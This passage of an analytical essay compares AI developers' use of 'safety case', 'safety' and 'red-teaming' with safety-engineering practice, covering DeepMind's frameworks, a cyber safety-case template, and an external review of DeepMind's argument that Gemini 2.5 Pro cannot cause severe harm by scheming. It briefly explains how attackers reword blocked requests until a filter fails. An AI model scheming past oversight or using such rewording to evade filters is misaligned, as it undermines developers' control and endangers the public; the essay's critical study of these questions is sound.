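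Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something only from conversations with employees, it must either get OpenAI's formal confirmation or establish the fact independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses.

Under these terms, outsiders can publish but cannot block a run, though publishing could embarrass the company into stopping one. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of a promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

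### Definitions compared with mentions

The table shows how four of these texts treat the seven features. A feature listed under "not included" is missing from the definition or from the passage where the company uses the term, but the company might still provide it elsewhere.

| Text | Definition in brief | Source cited | Keeps | Changes | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | Structured, evidenced argument that a system is safe enough in a given context | Ministry of Defence, 2007 | Context, hazard identification, argument, upkeep | Criterion appears within the case; reviewer may be internal | Legal duty holder |
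| Anthropic's "affirmative case", 2025 | Identifies risks from misaligned goals and explains how they became acceptable | None | Hazard identification, argument | Criterion is "acceptable levels"; company bodies review | Context, upkeep, duty holder |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk | None, but mentions other industries | Argument, upkeep, accountable leaders | Context is a training run; executives hold vetoes; dissent report looks for missed risks | Risk criterion |
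| OpenAI, November 2026 | None | None | Context, in the form of three stages | Review before each stage, perhaps by the advisory group | Hazard identification, risk criterion, argument, upkeep, duty holder |

All four texts either leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer or don't mention it. Buhl and colleagues give a number, but only as an example, and no authority has adopted it. The acceptable level of risk is the feature that Khlaaf and Myers West consider essential. It is the least developed of the seven features in the AI texts, and UL 4600 has the same gap.

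A careful definition lets a reader judge that a document falls short. For example, a developer's safety case that never justifies its capability thresholds fails by Buhl and colleagues' definition. OpenAI's September text allows a similar judgement, which OpenAI made about its own documents. The November sentence gives readers no standard to compare the documents with. They would have to see one of the documents to know whether the company had achieved what it was aiming for or had started using the name for something less ambitious.

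## What do safety engineers say has been lost, and are they right?

Most of the engineers' criticism of how AI writers use "safety case" comes from two papers. Khlaaf and Myers West (April 2025) mainly criticise AI companies' policies, especially Google DeepMind's. Feakins and colleagues (March 2026) mainly criticise research papers, including several from the UK institute. Both papers predate the guidelines OpenAI issued in autumn 2026. Some of the best evidence on these criticisms comes from reviewers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, who applied an engineering method to an AI template and later to a real AI safety case.

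### Setting a target or meeting one

Khlaaf and Myers West direct their most specific charge at Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The third of the framework's four levels of safeguards for releasing a dangerous model is titled "Safety case with red team validation" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). At this level, DeepMind wrote, "a robustness target is set based on a safety case". The robustness target is for how well the safeguards resist misuse. Khlaaf and Myers West object that safety cases do not produce targets. The target should come from the level of risk a society will accept, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it.

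But Khlaaf and Myers West do not quote DeepMind's next sentence, which allows release only after someone has demonstrated that the safeguards meet the target. The framework therefore required both a target and a demonstration, and DeepMind mistakenly called the target the "safety case". Better wording would fix that mistake, but DeepMind would still be responsible for both the target and the demonstration.

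Khlaaf and Myers West argue for separating risk measurement from decisions about acceptable risk, and they take their reason from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power he recommended limiting each person's risk of death to about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is also the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses for members of the public.

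DeepMind had already changed its description of a safety case when the critique appeared. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second version of its framework and said it would develop a safety case while preparing its safeguards, calling it "an assessable argument". That description is much closer to engineering usage than the earlier one.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object that DeepMind treats a safety case as a mitigation, or a way of reducing risk. The 2024 framework does list it in a table of mitigations. This is like an offshore operator counting the document that describes its gas detectors and shut-off valves as a third layer of protection. But DeepMind's level also includes real safeguards, such as misuse filters and monitoring of internal use, so the error is mostly in the level's title. Engineers also blur the distinction between safety cases and mitigations.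 Khlaaf and Myers West describe the safety case as the main activity through which engineers explore hazards, and that activity does reduce risk if it leads an operator to install another valve.

### What would a numerical target look like?

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies make claims too vague to verify. One example is that a model will not autonomously try to undermine its developer's safety measures or "cause large-scale catastrophe". The claim includes no number, and the companies do not explain what "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously" mean. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute the wording to Anthropic and DeepMind jointly, but it describes Anthropic's "affirmative case" and does not appear in the main text of DeepMind's 2024 framework.

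For contrast, they give a table of safety integrity levels (SILs). An SIL states how reliably a safeguard must work when it is needed:

| Level | How often the safeguard may fail when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

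Engineers find the level they need by working backwards from the risk criterion. On the gas platform described earlier, the most exposed worker's yearly risk without safeguards was 1 in 1,000, and the criterion was 1 in 20,000. The safeguards therefore have to reduce the risk by a factor of at least

(1/1,000) ÷ (1/20,000) = 20

which falls within SIL 1. The valves fail in one leak in ten, so they reduce the risk only by a factor of 10 and are not enough alone. Together with the power cut they reach 100, provided that the two safeguards fail independently.

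Nobody could do this calculation for "large-scale catastrophe", because the term does not specify how many deaths a developer has to prevent or how good its safeguards must be. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that such a claim is too vague.

It is less clear that the remedy has to be a number. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The template deliberately uses a qualitative threshold, which the researchers call the "most intellectually honest" choice for now. They say nobody can yet reliably check whether a frontier model meets a numerical threshold, so including one would suggest more rigour than the tests can support.

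The SIL table shows why they may be right. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests in testing. That would reduce risk by a factor of 100 if requests behaved like gas leaks, but an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each of 100 versions has an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The attacker can then publish the successful wording, and the filter may fail every time someone uses it.

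Safety engineers accept qualitative arguments, according to Feakins and colleagues, who also mention long-standing reservations about safety integrity levels (SILs). In 2005 Britain dropped its specific requirement for quantified risk assessment offshore. A safety case for an AI model could therefore do without a number, but it would still need a criterion that its author did not choose. Goemans and colleagues agree in principle. They call the acceptable level of risk a value judgement and assume that someone outside the process has already made it. Nobody has yet done so, and Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to make that judgement.

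Finally, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the term "safety case" suggests that AI companies meet military standards when they do not. DeepMind's 2024 framework doesn't mention a military safety standard, and DeepMind called it "exploratory and based on preliminary research", so a reader could infer military rigour only from the name. The charge would be stronger against a company that gave the same document to a defence buyer. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about this situation, but they give no example of a buyer who was misled in this way.

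### Justifying release after the fact

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI writers use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, say they focus on deployment decisions, and Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for the same purpose. In aerospace, by contrast, the argument begins with the design, and testing how a propeller withstands a bird strike is only one step in it. An AI developer could similarly change the training data to limit what a model learns about chemical weapons, or consider the dangers of a new architecture before building it.

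The AI papers do cover what happens after release. The cyber template includes continued monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss steps throughout a system's life. They also acknowledge that Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving (2025) discuss steps during development and ask how far current training methods encourage models to deceive. But Feakins and colleagues find these discussions too brief.

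The AI papers mostly leave out the design stage, probably because so many of them rely on inability arguments. If a model cannot do serious harm, how the developer built it hardly seems to matter. An offshore operator has to show more than that, because its risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose a test finds that a model falls just short of being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer might have been able to remove the most dangerous papers from its training data with little effort, but an inability argument gives it no reason to find out. The safety engineers' criticism is therefore right about design, but too sweeping about the rest of a model's life.

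Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and his co-authors for proposing separate documents for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case". They think this hides how decisions at one stage affect another. But Britain's offshore regulations required a separate safety case for a platform's design until 2005, so engineering has a precedent for dividing the work by stage.

Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive on organisational culture. They read Hilton and his co-authors as implying that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the reverse, because a more dangerous system needs a more careful organisation around it. The Nimrod accident supports their view, since the people responsible had listed the relevant hazard but did not follow it up.

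### A claim with its argument missing

Feakins and colleagues also found a specific fault in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues divide the risk of cyberattacks into the risk from conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and the risk from novel attacks, which do not.

Goemans and colleagues treat conventional attacks in detail. In one branch, the developer has to show that the model could not help an amateur to attack critical infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer tests the model on exercises that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer must then explain why a model that fails these exercises would also fail to help with a real attack, and show that the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues attach possible objections to these steps. One is that a developer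 under commercial pressure might choose exercises its model is bad at.

The branch on novel attacks is much less developed. Its main claim, C2.2, is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Three kinds of evidence support this claim directly: evidence of adequate monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol. Feakins and colleagues object that C2.2 should rest on an argument instead of evidence.

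This would be too strict as a general rule, because every argument in a safety case, including the one Feakins and colleagues sketch, eventually reaches a claim that rests directly on evidence. But C2.2 is far too broad to rest directly on its evidence. The claim is that there is no risk of an attack, while the evidence concerns how the developer would respond to one. A developer could have excellent monitoring and two well-written protocols while its model was helping someone invent a new kind of attack. Goemans and colleagues also define inability as being incapable of harm "even absent any safeguards", and monitoring and emergency shutdown are safeguards.

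Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, rebuilt this branch with the missing steps. The details are hypothetical, and they do not claim that the result is a strong argument. In simplified form, it goes like this:

| Step | Claim | Support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | Evidence about the monitoring | The evidence reflects real conditions |
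| 2 | The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | Evidence about the revision protocol | The evidence reflects real conditions |
| 3 | The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false | A successful test of the emergency protocol | The test was realistic |
| 4 | Detection and shutdown take at most seven days | Steps 1 to 3 | There is no delay between the steps |
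| 5 | A novel attack using AI does no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days | No past novel attack caused a greater loss in the seven days after its detection | Past attacks are a good guide to attacks using AI |
| 6 | The model poses no risk of harm from novel attacks | Steps 4 and 5 | Harm below $1 billion is acceptable |

Barrett and colleagues don't include the last assumption in their description, but the argument needs something like it to get from "no more than $1 billion" to "no risk". To write out the argument, they had to choose a criterion, although Goemans and colleagues had avoided a numerical one.

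The longer version is also easier to criticise. Barrett and colleagues add an objection to step 3, that a company under pressure might not follow its emergency protocol. Goemans and colleagues had raised a similar worry about developers' incentives, but the longer version shows exactly which step would fail. Another problem is that under step 2 the model may stay online for five days while staff revise a document. Steps 4 and 5 also cover different periods, since the seven days in step 4 include up to a day before anyone detects the attack, while step 5 counts historical losses only from detection. The assumption in step 5 is the weakest, since a novel attack is by definition unlike past ones.

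Feakins and colleagues are therefore right about C2.2, but the fault affects one branch of the template, and the rest includes much more of its reasoning.

### How much confidence is left?

Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The team writing a safety case first builds an argument in which every step follows logically from the evidence and stated assumptions. The team and outside critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

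Engineers can also use the method to estimate how confident to be in a conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried this on the argument for step 4, which has seven components: the evidence for each of the first three steps, the assumption behind each, and the assumption that there is no delay between them. They used invented figures, including 60% confidence that monitoring would detect every attack within a day. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in step 4. A more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts, gave zero.

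They then asked how confident a developer would have to be in each component to reach 95% confidence in step 4. If all seven are equally likely to hold, the answer is about 99.3%, because

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, particularly for claims about the future. The fragment is only a small part of the full template, and by the same arithmetic, an argument with fifty components would need about 99.9% confidence in each.

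These figures are not a reliable measure of how safe a model is. The multiplication treats the components as independent, although the same staff and budget may affect all of them. It also penalises thoroughness, since every extra step that carries any doubt lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such figures only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence estimates negatively and only one positively. They concluded that credible numbers were hard to get, but that trying to get them improved the safety case.

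Their work supports Feakins and colleagues' view that engineering methods can transfer to frontier AI, but it also uncovered a problem that the methods did not solve. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk left by any remaining doubt about the monitoring. Goemans and colleagues proposed monitoring because nobody can foresee what a novel attack would look like, and for the same reason nobody can convincingly assess that risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest more emphasis on resilience but leave the problem open, so a developer that followed engineering practice more closely would still face it.

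### Which hazards did the developer look for?

In traditional safety work, engineers define the system and its context, identify the hazards, and only then argue that they have controlled those hazards. Feakins and colleagues think AI writers have identified hazards inconsistently, because they start from a few dangerous capabilities and count only catastrophic harm.

Some safety engineers give the example of a developer that accidentally trains a model to pursue a slightly wrong goal. They ask who decides when this becomes a hazardous event, and whether it does so only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming. A model that flatters its users could cause psychological harm, but a safety case limited to catastrophes would leave that harm out.

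The cyber template does include a form of hazard analysis. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to combine types of attacker, methods of attack and targets, and to justify which combinations they test. They also mention two established engineering techniques for dividing up a model's risks as a whole, System-Theoretic Process Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis. But the template only sets out what a developer should do, so it is not evidence that any developer has done it.

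The best source on this question is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a real AI safety case. In 2025, DeepMind researchers published an argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing it. They praised the researchers for making their argument and some of its possible weaknesses unusually explicit.

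They also found gaps that match the engineers' charges closely:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Its researchers had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Khlaaf and Myers West would agree, but it left the reviewers without a criterion, so they had to choose their own, which included losses above $1 billion.
- The safety case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
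- DeepMind had not published the engineering documents that would normally identify hazards and estimate risks. It may have produced them and kept them private.

The missing hazard analysis seems to have affected the argument. DeepMind's researchers claimed that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the stealthiest humans to cause severe harm, partly because ordinary oversight prevents employees from causing it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. In both cases, an ordinary change reached an important system and the usual checks failed, without anyone having to hide anything.

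Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. Both accidents show that ordinary oversight does not always prevent severe harm, though neither shows what a scheming model would do. A systematic study of how such harm happens would probably have found examples like these.

The review is a preprint, and DeepMind had only limited involvement in it. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it purely as research. The review is still the strongest evidence for the engineers' view, because it concerns a real model and one of the most carefully argued documents an AI company has published.

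### Did AI writers revive a rejected idea?

Clymer and his colleagues proposed that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, later cited the proposal. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had already rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

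This is probably their weakest criticism. The Ministry rejected a new name for safety cases. Clymer and his colleagues wanted a second document written by a critic, which the Ministry was not considering. Engineers do something similar themselves. Assurance 2.0 has people other than the author look for faults, and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote "counter-cases" against it.

The objection has some merit as a complaint about terminology. Clymer and his colleagues gave an existing term a new meaning and said little about its history, so a British safety engineer might easily misunderstand them.

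### Does the borrowed justification still work?

Feakins and colleagues' most general argument concerns the reason for using safety cases at all. They set out the reasoning they find in the AI papers, and then add a condition of their own:

1. **Fact:** Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. **Premise:** Those industries have useful techniques that can be transferred to frontier AI.
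3. **Conclusion:** Developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
4. **Condition:** If no relevant techniques are transferred, the premise becomes irrelevant.

Feakins and colleagues write that the AI papers rely on industries having used safety cases "successfully", but in the passages they quote, Clymer and Buhl mention only that industries used them. Industries did use them, but the conclusion requires that they did so successfully. Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors, has acknowledged elsewhere that there is only weak evidence that safety cases work.

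The premise is plausible for some techniques and doubtful for others. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to expose hidden assumptions in part of the cyber template, but found it very hard to get credible numbers from it. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect that formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software behaves correctly, will be hard to apply to large neural networks.

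Even if both are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because another method might be better. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case requires people to collect evidence throughout development. This is a reasonable defense of the engineering version of the method, but it may not apply to an AI developer who writes the document at the end.

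The condition applies only if *no* relevant techniques are transferred. Feakins and colleagues say that every AI text they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some way. Goemans and colleagues, for instance, use CAE and defeaters. Taken literally, then, the argument does not refute the AI papers.

A weaker version of this criticism is more convincing. The fewer techniques AI writers borrow, the less they can rely on the safety record of the industries that use them. How much they lose depends on which part of a safety case makes systems safer, and nobody has measured that. The benefit may come from stating an argument clearly enough for critics to attack, in which case AI writers have borrowed the right part. But if it comes from changes engineers make to a design because they know they will have to defend it, an argument written after training misses most of the benefit.

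AI writers also give reasons for safety cases that do not depend on other industries. Goemans and colleagues say that developers already rely on unstated arguments when they use test results to justify a release, and that writing these arguments down shows exactly where people disagree. That is a good reason to write the argument down, but it doesn't justify calling the result a safety case.

### Can a model without a fixed use have a safety case?

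AI writers can answer several of the charges by pointing out that general-purpose models have open-ended uses. Khlaaf and Myers West insist on assessing specific uses. Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to specify the context further, but they mean matters such as whether outsiders can download the model, since the developer could not withdraw it once they had.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, offer a way to connect the two positions. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". All the authors work at the University of York, and Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique. They propose a safety case for the whole system in which people use an AI model, made up of several connected arguments:

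- An ethics argument explains how the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, have accepted any trade-off between safety and other values.
- A system argument identifies the hazards of a particular use and the ways of controlling them, such as human oversight.
- A model argument covers the AI component. For a model trained for one purpose, it concentrates on the training data and safety requirements. For a general-purpose model, it covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, using evidence such as capability evaluations and outside audits.

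Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records. The developer could argue that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, but the hospital would still have to argue that a doctor would notice if the model left out an allergy. Capability evaluations would clearly be only one part of this safety case.

Habli and colleagues also point out that claims about capabilities often assume a context without stating it. DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Causing harm this way would require a person with hostile intentions, access to the model and the necessary materials. The developer has therefore already assumed a user and circumstances, and could state them in its safety case. Even if a general-purpose model has no single bounded context, the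 developer can describe one for each route to harm.

The approach works less well when the developer releases a chatbot directly to the public. There is no hospital to write the system argument, so the developer would have to write it for millions of users with different purposes. It could cover only the most likely or most dangerous uses, but would still have to justify leaving out the others.

The York researchers do not try to reserve the term "safety case" for traditional engineering. They call the work on frontier AI safety cases "significant and essential", but say major gaps remain between it and the more immediate harms AI can cause in ordinary products. Feakins and colleagues likewise sketch a safety case for a frontier model. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to "catastrophic impact", and their explanation of the argument does not attach a level of risk to that claim.

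Khlaaf and Myers West are stricter. They say the BIG argument makes general claims about safety easier to verify, but object that it has no concrete risk thresholds. The same objection applies to the sketch by Feakins and colleagues. The engineers therefore agree that AI writers have left out too much, but disagree on whether a document can be a safety case without stating an acceptable level of risk.

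## Have AI developers redefined "safety" itself?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argued that the AI field was misusing both the word "safety" and the methods that go with it. Khlaaf is right that AI researchers often mean something different by the word than safety engineers do. It is less clear that AI developers are to blame, because governments, research institutes and academics also use the word in new ways, and some safety engineers want to change their own definition.

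### Harm from a system that works as intended

Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023 for Trail of Bits, a security company, but did not post it to the preprint server arXiv until June 2026. Her argument depends on the difference between a system requirement and a safety requirement. A system requirement states what a system has to do to satisfy the people who want it. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, including people who never asked for the system.

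She then quotes a definition of "value alignment" under which designers should make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She concludes that alignment is a kind of system requirement, because what people want from a system depends on their values.

Her example is a driverless car approaching a turn, where the system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. That is fairly gentle, since a car braking at this rate from 30 mph would take nearly seven seconds to stop. A car that always reached its lane by pushing in front of cyclists would meet the first requirement but fail the second, and making it better at reaching the lane would not help the cyclists.

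Engineers derive the second requirement by asking who could be hurt while the car does what it was designed to do. Khlaaf objects that AI developers can skip this question by "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent".

Koopman and Widen mention a real case of the same kind, in which a manufacturer programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The cars behaved as designed, but they were still recalled for a safety defect.

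A developer might reply that human values include not endangering cyclists, so a properly aligned car would wait for a gap. Khlaaf anticipates this reply, saying that even a system with well-intentioned specifications needs a risk assessment and additional oversight, because complex systems cause harm in ways nobody thought to specify against. This seems right, since an engineer who believed that a gas platform's designers had good values would still want to know whether its two safeguards shared a detector.

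Khlaaf separates alignment from safety too sharply. Her account of safety includes harm from failures that occur while a system is trying to meet its intent, and a model that pursues a goal its developers did not want has failed in this way. Alignment research therefore deals with one source of hazards. She is right that alignment is not a subset of safety, since a model that writes a limerick when asked for a sonnet has missed its user's intent without endangering anyone. Alignment and safety overlap, and a developer needs evidence about both.

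She also calls measures of alignment "subjective at best", but this does little to distinguish them from measures of safety, which also require someone to judge how much risk is acceptable. HSE's limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, is one such value judgement. The more important difference is whose interests count. Alignment depends on the intent of the people who build or use a system, whereas safety also concerns other people it could harm, such as the cyclist.

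Not all AI researchers have made the mistake she describes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, quote a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five colleagues. That paper, which helped set the field's early technical agenda, concerned "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by poor design. This definition includes harm, so it does not reduce safety to obedience. It could even cover the car that pushes in, if its designers never meant to make cyclists brake. But the word "unintended" excludes the cars that rolled through stop signs, because their manufacturer programmed them to do so.

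### Can a model be safe?

Roel Dobbe, who studies AI systems at Delft University of Technology, thinks the AI field also applies the word "safety" to the wrong thing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. The report's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", such as dangerous information. It defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as filters and a user interface, and did not count users as part of it.

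Dobbe draws on Leveson, who holds that safety is a property of a whole system in use, including the software, its operators, their instructions and their working environment. A model is one component of that system, and Dobbe says engineers can properly ask whether a component is reliable, but not whether it is safe.

He gives an example for each way in which reliability and safety can come apart:

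- A facial recognition system may identify people almost perfectly. If a malicious user wants to persecute a minority, its accuracy makes the harm worse.
- An AI model that forecasts the weather for airlines may often be wrong. Crews can update its forecasts with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so the errors are usually costly rather than dangerous.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but his discussion is more careful. He asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers, "In some ways, yes". He advises that many safety-critical organisations should use simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse more easily.

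Dobbe's distinction is sound, but it leaves more useful work to do on models than the word "oxymoron" suggests. A laboratory can measure how easily the gas on the platform ignites without knowing anything about the crew or the pipework. The result describes a hazard but doesn't prove that the platform is safe. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen also measures a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, what else they have and whether anyone would stop them, but an engineer still needs the test result to estimate the risk. Developers could accept Dobbe's argument and keep running their capability evaluations, as long as they described the results as evidence about a hazard.

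Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm", which the International AI Safety Report used for the results of malfunctions. He asks whose intentions matter. A user may not know that a chatbot invents medical facts, but its developer does, so the harm is foreseeable even if nobody wanted it. If people discuss only what users intended, they may leave users responsible for problems that only the developer could have prevented.

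Ninety-six experts contributed to the report Dobbe criticises, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. If its definition of safety was too narrow, many people outside the AI companies accepted the same mistake. Dobbe's explanation is fairly innocent. Computer scientists and software engineers dominate the field and naturally used the concepts they knew, and good safety practices for new technologies have often taken decades to develop. He also credits the report with recognising the need for system safety methods, although it left them out of its executive summary.

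### Red-teaming

AI developers have borrowed "red-teaming" in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether it can detect the attack and respond. In AI, according to Khlaaf, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs, after which the developer updates the model. She thinks the developers probably wanted boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers try unusual inputs to discover unknown ways a system can fail.

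Suppose a developer's testers find fifty prompts that make a model explain how to build a weapon, and the developer retrains the model until none of them works. The developer has learned something about the model, but not whether its staff would notice an outsider who had found another such prompt. A security red team would have tested that. A customer who knew the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity might assume the developer had tested both the model and the staff's ability to notice an attack.

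Khlaaf explains the mismatch by noting that security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. AI red-teaming mostly looks for harm that a model could do to others, so it is a safety test with a name taken from security. Some people in AI use the term more strictly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a red-teamer as someone who plays an ill-intentioned user under conditions close to real use. Their definition keeps the realistic attacker and leaves out only the test of the organisation's response.

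It is harder to say what developers should have done instead. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that red-teaming has replaced established methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. But in 2023 Khlaaf had called fault tree analysis and another of the methods they name unsuitable for AI. She explained that engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of flaws in its design, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

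She preferred methods that examine a whole system, and the complaint about red-teaming still makes sense if red-teaming is compared with those methods. Yet she admitted that many of the ways engineers gain confidence in ordinary software, including mathematical proof, do not transfer to machine learning. The designer of a machine-learning model decides how it will learn, but that does not determine what it will learn. AI developers therefore had to invent some of their tests. They could have avoided the confusion by giving these tests new names, though this would not have changed the tests' quality.

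### "Safety revisionism"

In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West made the complaint about terminology political. They accuse AI developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They think the new terms make it easier to adopt AI quickly, particularly in the military, by lowering the standard AI has to meet.

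Khlaaf and Myers West say that people in AI confuse safety with "capabilities" as well as with alignment. Research on capabilities examines whether a model could do something dangerous and how to stop that ability from spreading. They regard this mainly as a concern about misuse. Such research does not show whether a model that helps an army select targets will work properly in the field.

Their political argument begins with Starr's view that technologists should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable. In one of his examples, one technology disables a single person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each. Both cause the same number of days of disability. Many people would think the first much worse, and under what Starr called an individual value system it is, because each further day of disability harms the person more than the one before. An expert can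 count the days but has no special authority to decide whether every day should count equally.

In the driverless car example, a loose definition of safety can hide such a choice. If the only requirement is to reach the correct lane, nobody has to say how hard the car may force a cyclist to brake. Once an engineer writes down a limit of 2 metres per second squared, a cycling group can object and ask for 1. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI developers are deciding how much harm other people must accept, and that the public does not notice because the developers present these decisions as technical findings about alignment or capabilities.

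This part of the accusation is plausible, but a change of vocabulary probably isn't the main reason developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers could take over these decisions because legislatures and regulators had not set acceptable levels of risk for AI. A developer who used "safety" exactly as Khlaaf recommends would still have no official limit to apply and would have to choose its own, as people writing safety cases for driverless cars may do under UL 4600. Clearer language would make the developer's choice easier to see, but it wouldn't give anyone else the power to make it.

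The word "revisionism" also suggests a purpose. Developers benefit from a definition that is easier to meet, but this doesn't show they adopted it for that reason. Dobbe's explanation is that computer scientists used the tools they already had, which would have led to much the same definition.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite a 2025 speech by the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, as evidence that the new meaning of "safety" has done harm. Vance said that the AI future would be won by building, including building reliable power plants, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable partly because of traditional safety engineering. In their view, Vance could set safety against building because "safety" in AI had come to suggest speculation about the future. Vance, who opposed regulation, may also have found safety a convenient target,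 and he might have attacked it under any definition.

### Concept creep

Khlaaf's account suggests that "safety" has become too narrow a term. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) say it has become much wider. Both are researchers at the University of York, and one of them co-wrote the 2026 critique of AI safety cases. They draw on the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that concepts related to harm tend to expand over time.

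Haslam's examples include bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It later spread "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online, and "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as a single act or an unintended one. Haslam thought that such changes help people to recognise overlooked suffering but can also make serious cases seem trivial.

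To measure how far the meaning of "safety" has moved, Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. They chose this definition because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, because engineers apply it through recognised standards, and because it is reasonably clear. They acknowledge that safety scientists have other definitions.

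They find two main kinds of horizontal creep:

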